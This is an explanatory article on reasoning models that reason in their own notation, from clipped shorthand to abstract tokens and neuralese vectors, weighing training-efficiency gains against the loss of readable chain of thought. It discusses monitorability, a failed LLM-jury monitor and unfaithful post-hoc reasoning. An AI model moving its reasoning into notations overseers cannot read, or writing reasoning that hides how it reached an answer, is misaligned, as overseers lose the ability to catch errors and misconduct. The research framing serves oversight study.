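# Reasoning models that use their own notation: gains in training efficiency and the loss of readable reasoning

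## What does it mean for a reasoning model to have its own notation?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought (CoT), before it gives an answer. These steps are mostly in English or another human language, so people can read them, but the model's design doesn't require this. In training, a model may instead come to reason in clipped or repurposed words, invented symbols, or lists of numbers that never become text. The term "own notation" covers all of these. Researchers are interested in such notations because they might make models cheaper to train or run. But people and monitoring programs currently read the chain of thought to catch errors and misconduct, and they may be unable to read what replaces it.

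### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. To produce the next token, the model turns each token so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms them. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. It yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the text. The model then runs another forward pass to produce the next token.

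Because the stack of layers has a fixed height, a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results travel only upward through the layers. A later position in the text can use what earlier positions computed at lower layers, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, concludes that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do without writing any intermediate reasoning. As that capability grows, fewer tasks require the model to write out its reasoning.

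The chain of thought is otherwise ordinary output. *What Is Reasoning*, by the programmer Ronacher (2026), explains that special marker tokens open and close the working, and a parser sends the text between them to a separate stream that users often never see. The model learned in training to put its working there, and training can also change how the working is written.

### Why the reward does not require English

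Much of that training is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is a rollout. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives an unusually full account of the method. For its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese developer used two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between the right markers. The model produced 16 rollouts per question, and each rollout *i* with reward *r* received an "advantage":

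A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Suppose the answer to a question is 120 km and 4 of the 16 rollouts reach it. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the group's scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the four successes and lowers the probability of those in the other twelve. If all 16 rollouts use the markers properly, the format reward adds the same amount to every score and cancels out. The wording between the markers does not enter the calculation, so a rollout that reaches 120 in Chinese or in a private code also gets +1.73.

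Two things still keep the model's reasoning close to human language. The model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on human text, which leaves it with what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a strong tendency to use words much as people do. DeepSeek's training objective also included a small penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model. But the engineers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to prevent slow drift.

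During this training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The mixing shows that the training left the choice of language open, though it is far from inventing a new language.

### One problem in five notations

One exercise can show the range of possible notations. A car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for 30 minutes, and returns at 80 km/h. The whole trip takes 4 hours. How far is it from A to B? *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, prints this problem with a solution in words and a string of invented symbols. The symbols in the table come from that paper, while the shorthand and the vectors are made up for illustration.

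| Form | Reasoning before the answer "120 km" |
|---|---|
| Full sentences | Let d be the distance. The drive out takes d/60 hours, the rest half an hour, and the drive back d/80 hours. The driving alone therefore takes 3.5 hours. Since d/60 and d/80 add up to 7d/240, d must be 120. |
| Terse algebra | d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4; 7d/240 = 3.5; d = 120 |
| Drifted shorthand | rest out 3.5. braid 60 80, 7/240. flip 120 harbor |
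| Abstract tokens | C AE F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F |
| Vectors | (0.83, −1.42, 0.07, …), then (−0.31, 0.96, 1.18, …), and so on, with perhaps thousands of numbers in each |

Brevity alone does not make reasoning unreadable. The algebra is far shorter than the sentences, but it uses a human notation, so anyone who has learned school mathematics can check it.

Shorthand is reasoning that still uses ordinary tokens but clips the phrasing or shifts the meanings of words. Clipped phrasing stays fairly readable, since a reader can guess that "rest out 3.5" means "take away the rest, leaving 3.5 hours". Words with shifted meanings are harder to understand. In the example, "braid" stands for adding two travel times over the same unknown distance, and "harbor" means "checked, stop here". A reader who takes these words in their usual English sense will be misled, and would have to compare many examples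 to work out how they are used.

Abstract tokens don't even look like language. They are new symbols added to a model's vocabulary, and they have no meaning until the model learns to use them in training. Ramji and colleagues added 64 of them and let the model write a sequence of at most 128 per problem. A reader can't tell from the printed string which symbol, if any, stands for the half-hour rest. But researchers can still store the string, search it and compare it with others, because its symbols are separate and repeatable.

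The last row shows latent reasoning, often called neuralese, in which the model carries its reasoning from step to step in internal vectors instead of written tokens. The table prints the numbers in these vectors, but they are not text, and there is no dictionary for translating them. In a related design, recurrent depth, the model passes the output of a group of layers back through the same layers before it writes a token. A model built this way is called a looped transformer. It may still write a chain of thought in plain English, but it does more unwritten computation for each word.

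### Examples, tokens and computing cost

A compact notation can be "more efficient" in several senses. Sample efficiency is how few training examples or practice attempts a model needs to reach a given performance. Token efficiency is how few tokens the trained model writes to reach that performance. Total computation is the work of training plus the work of every later use. The invented figures below compare three models that end up equally accurate. Each pass through the layers counts as one unit of work, and the totals exclude the computation needed to update the model during training.

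| | Ordinary language | Compact notation | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems needed | 10,000 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| Trips through the layers per token | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Training work, at 16 attempts per problem | 160 million | 320 million | 128 million |
| Work per answer after training | 1,000 | 100 | 1,600 |

A model using the compact notation writes a tenth as many tokens per answer but needs twenty times as many practice problems. This doubles the cost of training, and the developer recovers the extra cost only after the model has produced about 178,000 answers. The looped model needs half as many practice problems as the ordinary one and writes fewer than half as many tokens, but each answer takes more computation, so its total cost exceeds the ordinary model's after about 53,000 answers.

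Papers usually report only some of these quantities. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Ramji and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model using abstract tokens wrote an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer, compared with 1,671 for the same model trained to reason in words. Accuracy was 90.8% with abstract tokens and 92.6% with words. This is a large gain in token efficiency for a small loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence of a gain in sample efficiency, because training the abstract version took 600,000 worked examples followed by a million practice episodes.

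### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Overseers could lose two separate things, legibility and coverage. Legibility is how well a reader can follow the written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) score it from 0 to 4 for a human reader with the user's own language skills. The algebra for the car problem would score well, and the string of abstract tokens would get 0. They score coverage separately, as whether the reasoning includes all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read can have full coverage if a translator finds every step in it. A reader therefore cannot tell from its appearance whether an illegible string contains a complete solution or almost nothing.

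Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the car problem includes the note "the answer key has 120 km", and the model copies the number, then writes out algebra that played no part in its choice. The reasoning is unfaithful even though every line is legible and correct. Detecting this is difficult because it requires evidence about the model's internal computation, which the text alone cannot provide.

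Monitorability is how well a monitor, human or automated, can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what it can observe. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, describe a case where plain language was not enough. A model analysing code claimed that embedded null characters would make the program write past the end of its memory buffer. A jury of three language models accepted this analysis, even though they had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. Across 59 held-out cases, the jury's labels exactly matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

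Two human reviewers given the same material agreed with each other noticeably more than either agreed with the jury, so the jury was at least partly at fault, and a stronger monitor might have caught the error. Similarly, a program might learn to detect warning signs in a model's own notation even if no person can follow it. Emmons and colleagues therefore treat human monitoring as a lower bound on what monitors in general can do.

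Successful monitoring does not show that the reasoning is faithful either. In their second study, Li and colleagues tested a monitor on questions that contained a hint attributed to an authority, and it correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that had not. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. A simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so reading the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success.

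### Where the word "neuralese" comes from

Machine-made codes are older than reasoning models. In 2016 and 2017, several groups trained small neural networks, called agents, to cooperate by exchanging messages with no preset meanings. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early example. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), Mordatch and Abbeel gave simulated agents up to 20 initially meaningless symbols and a shared reward for tasks such as getting one another to the right place. The agents came to use separate symbols for places, actions and each other. A penalty on large vocabularies encouraged this structure.

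Agents with fewer restrictions developed much stranger codes. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one agent questioned another about a hidden object that varied in colour, shape and style. Given a large vocabulary, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the entire object. The number pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant "red, triangle, filled". The agents scored almost perfectly on the objects they had trained with but only 25.6% on new combinations of these attributes. Shrinking the vocabulary and removing one agent's memory produced symbols with stable meanings.

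Agents that started with English could also drift away from it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook first trained bots on human negotiations, then let them practise against each other for reward. When the team updated both bots, they diverged from human language, so the team kept one fixed and mixed in further training on human dialogues.

The name "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), which used it for the artificial language in which agents exchanged messages. In one game, the agents drove two cars that had to cross an intersection without seeing each other, and their messages were vectors of 64 numbers. An onlooker could not tell whether a message gave a position or announced that a car was entering the intersection. Andreas and colleagues translated each message into the human phrase that would leave a listener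 with the most similar belief about the sender's situation. In an example from their talk slides, six numbers, beginning 1.0 and 2.3, are translated as "all clear". The driving messages were hard to translate. A simulated human listener choosing between two possible situations was right 57% of the time with translated messages, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for the agents themselves.

In that work, separate agents passed the vectors to each other. In discussions of reasoning models, "neuralese" later came to mean vectors that a single model passes forward to its own later steps. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a scenario, describes an imagined breakthrough called "neuralese recurrence and memory". The passage, quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, compares current models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write everything down to make progress.

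The term "neuralese" reached the general press in September 2026, after *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Based on the leaks, *What is neuralese?* (Linch, 2026) described Astra as a hybrid that appears to reuse some of its internal layers in a loop and still needs a chain of thought in natural language to reason well.

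## Why might a compact notation reduce the examples a model needs?

A notation that shortens a model's reasoning saves tokens by definition, but it is less obvious why it should also let the model learn from fewer examples. The argument mostly concerns reinforcement learning, where most attempts at a hard problem fail. A model that builds solutions from fewer, larger steps might find a correct one sooner, and it might then be easier to determine during training which steps were responsible. Shorter attempts also use less compute, so a developer can run more of them.

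### Fewer choices per solution

Suppose a problem takes 20 correct moves in a row, and a model picks each one correctly with probability 0.7. A rollout then succeeds with probability 0.7^20, or about once in 1,250 attempts. Now suppose the model has larger moves, each replacing four of the original ones, so it needs only five. If it picks each of these correctly with probability 0.6, a rollout succeeds with probability 0.6^5, or about once in 13 attempts.

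This matters because the model learns little from failed attempts. If all 16 rollouts in one of DeepSeek's groups fail, their advantages are all zero and the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update. About 1.3% of groups would contain a success with the small moves, compared with about 73% with the larger moves.

Most of this gain comes from the assumed 0.6 chance of choosing each larger move correctly. The chance of getting four small moves right in a row is 0.7^4, or about 0.24. If the model chose each larger move correctly only 24% of the time, it would succeed no more often than before. Giving a four-move sequence its own symbol therefore helps only if the model can choose the symbol correctly more often than it gets all four moves right. This might happen because other problems have already made that sequence a familiar unit.

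Clipped shorthand that leaves out words without removing choices could save many tokens but hardly reduce the search. Suppose the 20 moves sit among 980 words of connecting prose, and each of those words has a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing the solution. Deleting the prose would shorten the text by 98% but improve the odds of success only from about 1 in 1,380 to 1 in 1,250.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

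After a success, training still has to work out which choices led to the reward, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. The standard policy-gradient method estimates how to change the model's weights θ from a single rollout:

ĝ = (R − b) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_H), where u_t = ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here H is the number of steps, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The term π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability of step a_t given the text so far, s_t, and u_t is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The same factor, R − b, multiplies every term, so a correct rollout reinforces its useless steps along with its decisive ones. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter rollouts. In long tasks, one wrong action on the third turn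 can cause dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

Over many rollouts the useless steps average out, but each one adds noise. Given the text so far, every u_t has an average of zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the reward is also nearly independent of any single step, and each u_t has an average squared length of σ², then

Var(ĝ) ≈ E[(R − b)²] × H × σ²

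Under these assumptions, variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled steps. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, also derives approximately linear growth. Going from 20 moves to 5 would cut the variance to a quarter, as long as σ² did not rise. Deleting the connecting prose can also reduce variance, although it barely affects search. Li (2026) points out in *The Variance of Thought* that a model may spread its probability over paraphrases that all lead to the same expected reward. The choice among them does not affect success, but it still adds a term to the sum.

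*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) describes much faster growth, with gradient variance rising exponentially with length. It says this growth caused REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, to collapse on long tasks. On WebShop, an online-shopping test, the model's score fell from 0.327 before training to zero by step 80. However, exponential growth cannot come from a single reward between 0 and 1 alone, because the variance of that reward is at most 0.25, however long the rollout.

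Li shows how the number of rollouts can grow exponentially even if the variance doesn't. Imagine a chain of choices in which any wrong choice means failure. The model makes the current choice correctly with probability p, and the rest of the chain succeeds with probability P. Choosing correctly then raises the expected reward by (1 − p)P, which is tiny when the chain is long, because most rollouts that begin correctly go wrong later. To measure that benefit with noise no larger than the benefit itself, training needs about

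n ≈ 1 / ((1 − p)² × P)

rollouts that contain the correct choice. For the first of the 20 small moves, that is about 9,700 rollouts. For the first of the five larger moves, it is about 48.

Developers can also reduce the number of examples needed without a new notation. They can train a critic, a model that estimates the chance of success from each intermediate point, and judge each step by how much it changes the estimate. Li shows that this keeps the number of examples from growing exponentially, provided the critic's errors stay small relative to the probabilities it estimates. A critic makes better use of successful attempts, but the model still has to produce some for the critic to learn from.

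*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct demonstration of both effects. The Google team pretrained small networks on recordings of grid-world agents and simulated four-legged robots visiting coloured locations. New tasks required longer routes in unfamiliar orders, with one reward at the end. When a pretrained network sampled its actions one at a time, it completed a route about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

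The team then trained a second network to steer the first through its internal vectors. Without any labels, this controller learned to hold one setting for many time steps and switch when the agent reached a location, so each setting worked much like the instruction "go to blue". Reinforcement learning over these settings reached a high success rate, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. One alternative, in which the controller had to choose a new setting at every time step, also began with a high success rate but failed to learn from there. The controller evidently needed to make fewer decisions as well as search better.

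The researchers designed these tasks around subgoals that a network could recombine, and they caution against overinterpreting results from such a controlled setting. They also had to freeze the pretrained network, because when they trained both networks together, the useful settings did not emerge and success stayed close to zero.

### More attempts for the same computation

According to Zhang, rollouts range from about 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, so 16 attempts at one question take about 368,000 tokens. If a notation made each rollout a tenth as long without changing its chance of success, the same number of tokens would be enough for 160 attempts. On a problem the model solves once in 1,250 attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1.3% to 12%.

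The tenfold reduction is in computation. The model makes more attempts than before, so it isn't learning more from each attempt, but it may learn more from each practice problem, which is valuable when problems with checkable answers are scarce. The actual reduction would be less than tenfold wherever scoring is slow, because a slow set of software tests takes just as long after a short rollout as after a long one.

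### When larger steps help

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out when larger actions, or "skills", make learning easier. They studied settings in which every action has a fixed result and the only reward comes at the goal. They defined two kinds of difficulty:

- Learning difficulty is |A| × E[d], the number of available actions multiplied by the average length of the shortest solution.
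- Exploration difficulty is E[−log q], where q is the probability that random actions reach the goal.

Skills shorten the solutions but add to the list of actions, so they can make learning difficulty better or worse. The outcome depends on how compressible the solutions are, meaning how far shared patterns allow a shorter description of them. For macroactions, which are fixed sequences such as "left, left, up", Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama prove a limit:

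new difficulty / old difficulty ≥ (|A₊| × log |A₀|) / (|A₀| × log |A₊|) × IC

Here |A₀| and |A₊| are the numbers of actions before and after the addition, and IC measures incompressibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit holds when no sequence of actions solves two different starting positions, as is true of the 2×2 Rubik's cube. The version studied has three basic turns and an incompressibility of 0.81. By the formula, adding one macroaction can reduce learning difficulty by at most 15%, and adding three by at most 1%. Adding four or more must increase it. An automatic tool that searches for useful macroactions recommended none for the cube.

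The researchers also tried more flexible skills, which a program had learned and which could respond to the situation.

| Environment | Incompressibility | Practice needed with skills, as a fraction of practice without |
|---|---|---|
| Walking around a cliff | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| Collecting two objects in a grid | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 2×2 Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 |

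The results fall in the order the theory predicts. The cliff walk result is the most striking but the least informative, because the walk always starts from the same place and a single skill can contain the whole solution. The error margins for the two puzzles overlap. The researchers also recorded a ratio of 1 whenever skills failed to reduce the practice needed, so the table cannot show whether skills ever increased it.

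Fixed sequences are the least useful kind of skill because they apply in so few situations. In the car problem from the previous section, a symbol that meant "d/60 plus d/80 is 7d/240" would help only with those two speeds. The invented word "braid", which combined any two travel times over the same distance, would work in many problems. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama also prove that skills improve exploration more readily than they improve learning from experience, and that in some settings a set of skills improves exploration but harms learning from experience.

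*Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a similar trade-off. It gives a bound on the number of rounds of improvement that reinforcement learning needs. The bound grows with the number of available actions and shrinks as each action covers more steps. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay (a discount of 0.99), four-step actions reduce the bound to about a quarter of its value for single-step actions. Having about four times as many actions to choose from cancels the gain.

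Zhang and colleagues then trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on code with rationales (reasoning steps) added before blocks of code. On two programming benchmarks, these models scored 4 points higher on average than models trained to predict the code alone, and learned faster in later reinforcement learning. The larger unit here was a stated intention, so a developer may be able to get this benefit without a private notation. The experiment doesn't show whether the models gained from having fewer decisions to make or from seeing explanations.

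### Libraries of reusable parts

Systems that extend their own language have been studied longest in program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that fit a few examples. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that repeats three steps. It first searches for programs that solve its practice tasks. It then looks for parts that those programs share and adds them to a library as new functions, choosing the functions that minimise the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it. Finally, it trains a neural network to guess which functions a new task will need.

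After six cycles, DreamCoder could sort a list of numbers with five function calls, and it found that program in under ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it. This comparison somewhat overstates the library's benefit, because the brute-force search had no neural network to guide it.

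Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of search as roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of likely options at each step and depth is the length of the program. Adding a library of routines reduces depth but increases breadth. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible programs. Adding 90 well-chosen four-step routines shortens the program to five steps with 100 options each, or 10^10 possible programs. Adding all 10,000 possible four-step routines would bring the total back to about 10^20, so the smaller library reduces the search because it leaves out nearly all of them.

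DreamCoder's compact language also remained readable. Its sorting program amounts to "take the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on", which is clearer than the 32-call version. *VeriBase* (2026), a paper on libraries of theorems for checking software, describes several later systems that continue this approach. LILO pairs a language model with a faster method of finding shared parts, and automatically documents each new function. DreamProver builds a library of lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians reuse in longer proofs.

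Most of these systems compress solutions they have already found, which helps only if future problems reuse the same parts. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) examines this difficulty when the learner must build its library before it knows what tasks will come. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a search for a library in which every given task has at least one solution, without relying on old solutions. A reasoning notation faces the same risk, since symbols that compress earlier algebra problems may be useless for geometry.

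### New symbols start without meaning

DreamCoder's functions work as soon as they enter the library, because each is a piece of code that a computer can run. A new symbol in a language model's vocabulary has no code to define it. A model guessing at random among 50 new symbols would produce a particular sequence of five once in 50^5, or 312.5 million, attempts on average. That is 250,000 times as many attempts as for the 20 small moves at the start of this section.

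The calculation assumes that only one sequence works, though in practice many might. But before training, no sequence helps the model solve the problem. Whichever symbols it writes, the model succeeds about as often as it would without a chain of thought, so the reward barely favors one string over another. The symbols have to become useful before reinforcement learning can refine their use, and developers usually use additional worked examples to make them useful.

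*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that rare actions can also produce disproportionately large gradients. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, a small probability magnifies the update. The usual output layer of a language model limits this effect, because ∇π tends to shrink along with π. Still, an unlikely symbol that appears in a successful rollout can receive a large update even if it didn't contribute to the success.

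### What the model already has in ordinary language

Pretraining gives a model extensive practice with English but none with a newly invented notation. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an online essay, points out that pretraining text spells out its reasoning in natural language, and that no comparable body of text exists in continuous vectors. None exists in invented symbols either. The essay adds that retraining a model to reason differently might use more resources than it saves, and that the model would still have to translate its conclusions into words for its users.

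According to the essay, this advantage might shrink as models learn more from their own attempts, because they then depend less on the language of their original text. Developers once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were about equal. A commenter on the essay argued that readable reasoning also helps because a model that can read its own working can find a mistake, insert a correction and train on the improved version.

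Written steps can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, analyse a learner that sees worked solutions as well as answers. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right answer on 99% of questions. A learner that sees only answers needs about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of catching the error. If the rule's intermediate steps differ from the correct ones on half of all questions, a learner that also sees the steps needs only five examples.

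Their general result for a finite set of possible rules is

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

where m is a sufficient number of worked examples, |H| is the number of possible rules and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The quantity I(ε), the "CoT information", measures how well the steps expose rules whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. To compute it, take each such rule, find the probability p that its steps and answer both match the correct ones, and use the smallest value of −log p. With answers alone, the denominator is about ε. When the steps are informative, I(ε) can be far larger than ε, and the learner then needs far fewer examples.

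Altabaa and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, the learner had to identify a simple machine that reads ten symbols, changing its internal state as it reads, and then accepts or rejects the string. The theory predicted that showing the learner the sequence of states would cut the examples needed about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100- and 1,000-fold. In the second, each new symbol depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight. The predicted reduction was 6-fold, and the measured reduction was about 5-fold.

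These results count against a compact notation in one respect, because a fixed abbreviation of the detailed steps can never raise I(ε). Two rules that produce the same steps also produce the same abbreviation, and I(ε) falls whenever the abbreviation hides a useful difference. The loss may be small, however. When the researchers revealed only the beginning of the machine's sequence of states, it contained most of the information.

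The theory doesn't favour English as such. The steps in the first simulation were machine states, which are already symbols. Altabaa and colleagues suggest designing reasoning traces as a code in which different procedures look as different as possible, so that a learner can tell them apart quickly. They also show that worked steps can do harm. If a learner can reproduce the answers but not the steps it has to imitate, it may do better to ignore the steps. A model whose internal methods differ greatly from human ones might be in that position. In practice, English has an advantage because people have already written so many worked solutions in it. This advantage applies when a model learns from those solutions, and the theory does not cover a model that practises on its own steps.

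### Where the gain should appear

A compact notation should reduce the number of examples a model needs when the same parts recur across problems, including new ones, and a few symbols can cover those parts. Routine algebra and repetitive programming tasks are plausible candidates. The notation is unlikely to help when solutions have little in common, because each added symbol makes it harder to choose the next one and rarely shortens a solution.

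The saving should also be greatest on problems that the model rarely solves. If practice in ordinary language raises the accuracy of each small move from 0.7 to 0.9, a 20-move solution succeeds about once in 8 attempts, which is more often than a solution with five larger moves at 0.6 accuracy each. A critic or step-by-step feedback would reduce the saving further, since both help with credit assignment in any notation.

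The model must also be able to learn the symbols from fewer examples than they later save. Ramji and colleagues used 600,000 worked examples to train their abstract notation. Suppose that teaching the larger moves took the same number, and that one worked example counts as one practice attempt. If the model gets each larger move right with probability 0.6, it needs about 1,240 fewer attempts to reach its first success on each problem, so the savings match the 600,000 examples after about 480 problems. At 0.3 this takes about 710 problems, and at 0.24 it never happens because the notation saves no attempts.

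## How is a model taught a vocabulary of invented symbols?

Because new symbols have no meaning at first, Ramji and colleagues start from reasoning in words. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, trains a model to pass the content of a written solution through a string of symbols, removes the written solution, and then uses reinforcement learning to improve the strings. Other groups' notations stay closer to text and are easier to read, but they usually either save less or lose more accuracy.

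### An alphabet without meanings

The researchers add 64 symbols to the vocabulary of an existing model, plus two markers that open and close the abstract passage. The model represents each symbol or word as a vector called an embedding. Pretraining has already shaped the embeddings of ordinary words, but each new symbol's embedding starts as random numbers.

A model trained on text would almost never pick these symbols over the roughly 150,000 tokens it already has, so the software forces it to. Between the two markers, the software sets the probability of every token except the 64 symbols and the closing marker to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. If the symbols and the closing marker originally had a combined probability of 2%, and the symbol F had 0.5%, F's probability becomes 25%. The software inserts the closing marker after at most 128 symbols, and the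 model then writes its answer in ordinary tokens without restriction.

### Learning from a written solution

Each warm-up example contains a prompt, a solution in words and an answer. The researchers insert a string of symbols between the solution and the answer. In the first round they choose the symbols at random, with a few for each step of the solution. They then limit which parts of the text the model can use at each point:

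| While the model processes | Prompt | Written solution | Symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the symbols | visible | visible | earlier ones visible | not yet written |
| the answer | visible | hidden | visible | earlier words visible |

A transformer combines information from different positions through a mechanism called attention, and a "mask" can block chosen connections between positions. Here the mask blocks the connections between the answer and the written solution, so to predict the answer well, the model has to store something useful about the solution in its internal vectors at the symbol positions. For the car problem, those vectors might hold the distance or the equation for computing it.

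Ramji and colleagues express the restriction as a bound on information:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

X is the prompt, C the written solution, Z the string of symbols, Y the answer, and H the vectors at the symbol positions. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable gives about another. The inequality means the answer can contain no more information about the written solution than those vectors do. A longer string has more vectors, which raises the limit.

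The limit is loose, because each vector contains thousands of numbers and could hold far more information than which symbol was chosen. In the first round the symbols are random and carry no information about the solution, so any useful information passes through the vectors. At this point the model may have learned to store information at the symbol positions without learning to choose symbols well.

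The other half of each round, called self-distillation, removes the written solution. The model sees only the prompt, writes its own string of symbols, and trains on that string followed by the reference answer. The vectors at the symbol positions can now depend only on the prompt and the symbols chosen so far, as they will when people use the model. Training runs for three rounds. In the second and third, the model also replaces the random symbols in the masked examples with ones it chooses while seeing the written solution.

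### Rewarding strings that lead to good answers

The researchers add reinforcement learning because the warm-up never compares one string with another. The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, each consisting of a string of symbols and an answer. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and helpfulness. As in DeepSeek's method, an attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts score 9, 8, 4 and 3, their advantages are about +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18. The update makes both the symbols and the answer words in the two better attempts more likely, so some of the improvement may come from better answer-writing rather than better strings. The training also penalizes the model for moving far from its state after the warm-up.

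### How well it works

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version on answers alone, one to reason in words using supervised training and reinforcement learning, and one to use symbols. Parentheses show the average token count, including the answer.

| Test | Answers only | Reasoning in words | Abstract symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
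| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 85.8 (394) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 39.4 (499) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 18.9 (2,745) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 51.3 (331) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 54.9 (298) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |

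Reasoning in the symbols scores within about two points of reasoning in words on every test, and slightly higher on two. The pattern is similar for models with 3, 4 and 32 billion parameters. The symbols reduce the number of tokens most on MATH-500, by 11.6 times, and by 2.2 to 7.9 times on the other tests.

The AIME figures show a limit of the method. The model can write at most 128 symbols but used 3,438 tokens per problem, so at least 3,300 were ordinary tokens in the answer. On the hardest problems, the model evidently still did most of its written working in readable form, after the abstract passage. The accuracy gap between words and symbols on AIME is also only about a third of a problem out of 30.

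On easier problems, the readable working can disappear entirely. One example asks how many five-digit numbers are divisible by 5 and have digits that sum to 20. The version that reasons in words splits the problem into cases and takes about a page to count them. The abstract version writes a string of symbols and then gives the correct answer, 1,116, without explanation.

The comparison is also limited because the researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode. They instead compared the symbolic version with one they had trained on the same data to reason in words. This tests the two notations fairly under equal training, but it doesn't compare the symbols with the longest and strongest reasoning these models can produce.

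Both stages of training were necessary. The 8B model scored 82.0% on MATH-500 with reinforcement learning alone, slightly below its 82.4% before any training, and 88.0% with the warm-up alone. The cold-start argument in the previous section would predict the failure without a warm-up.

### Do the symbols carry information, or give the model room to compute?

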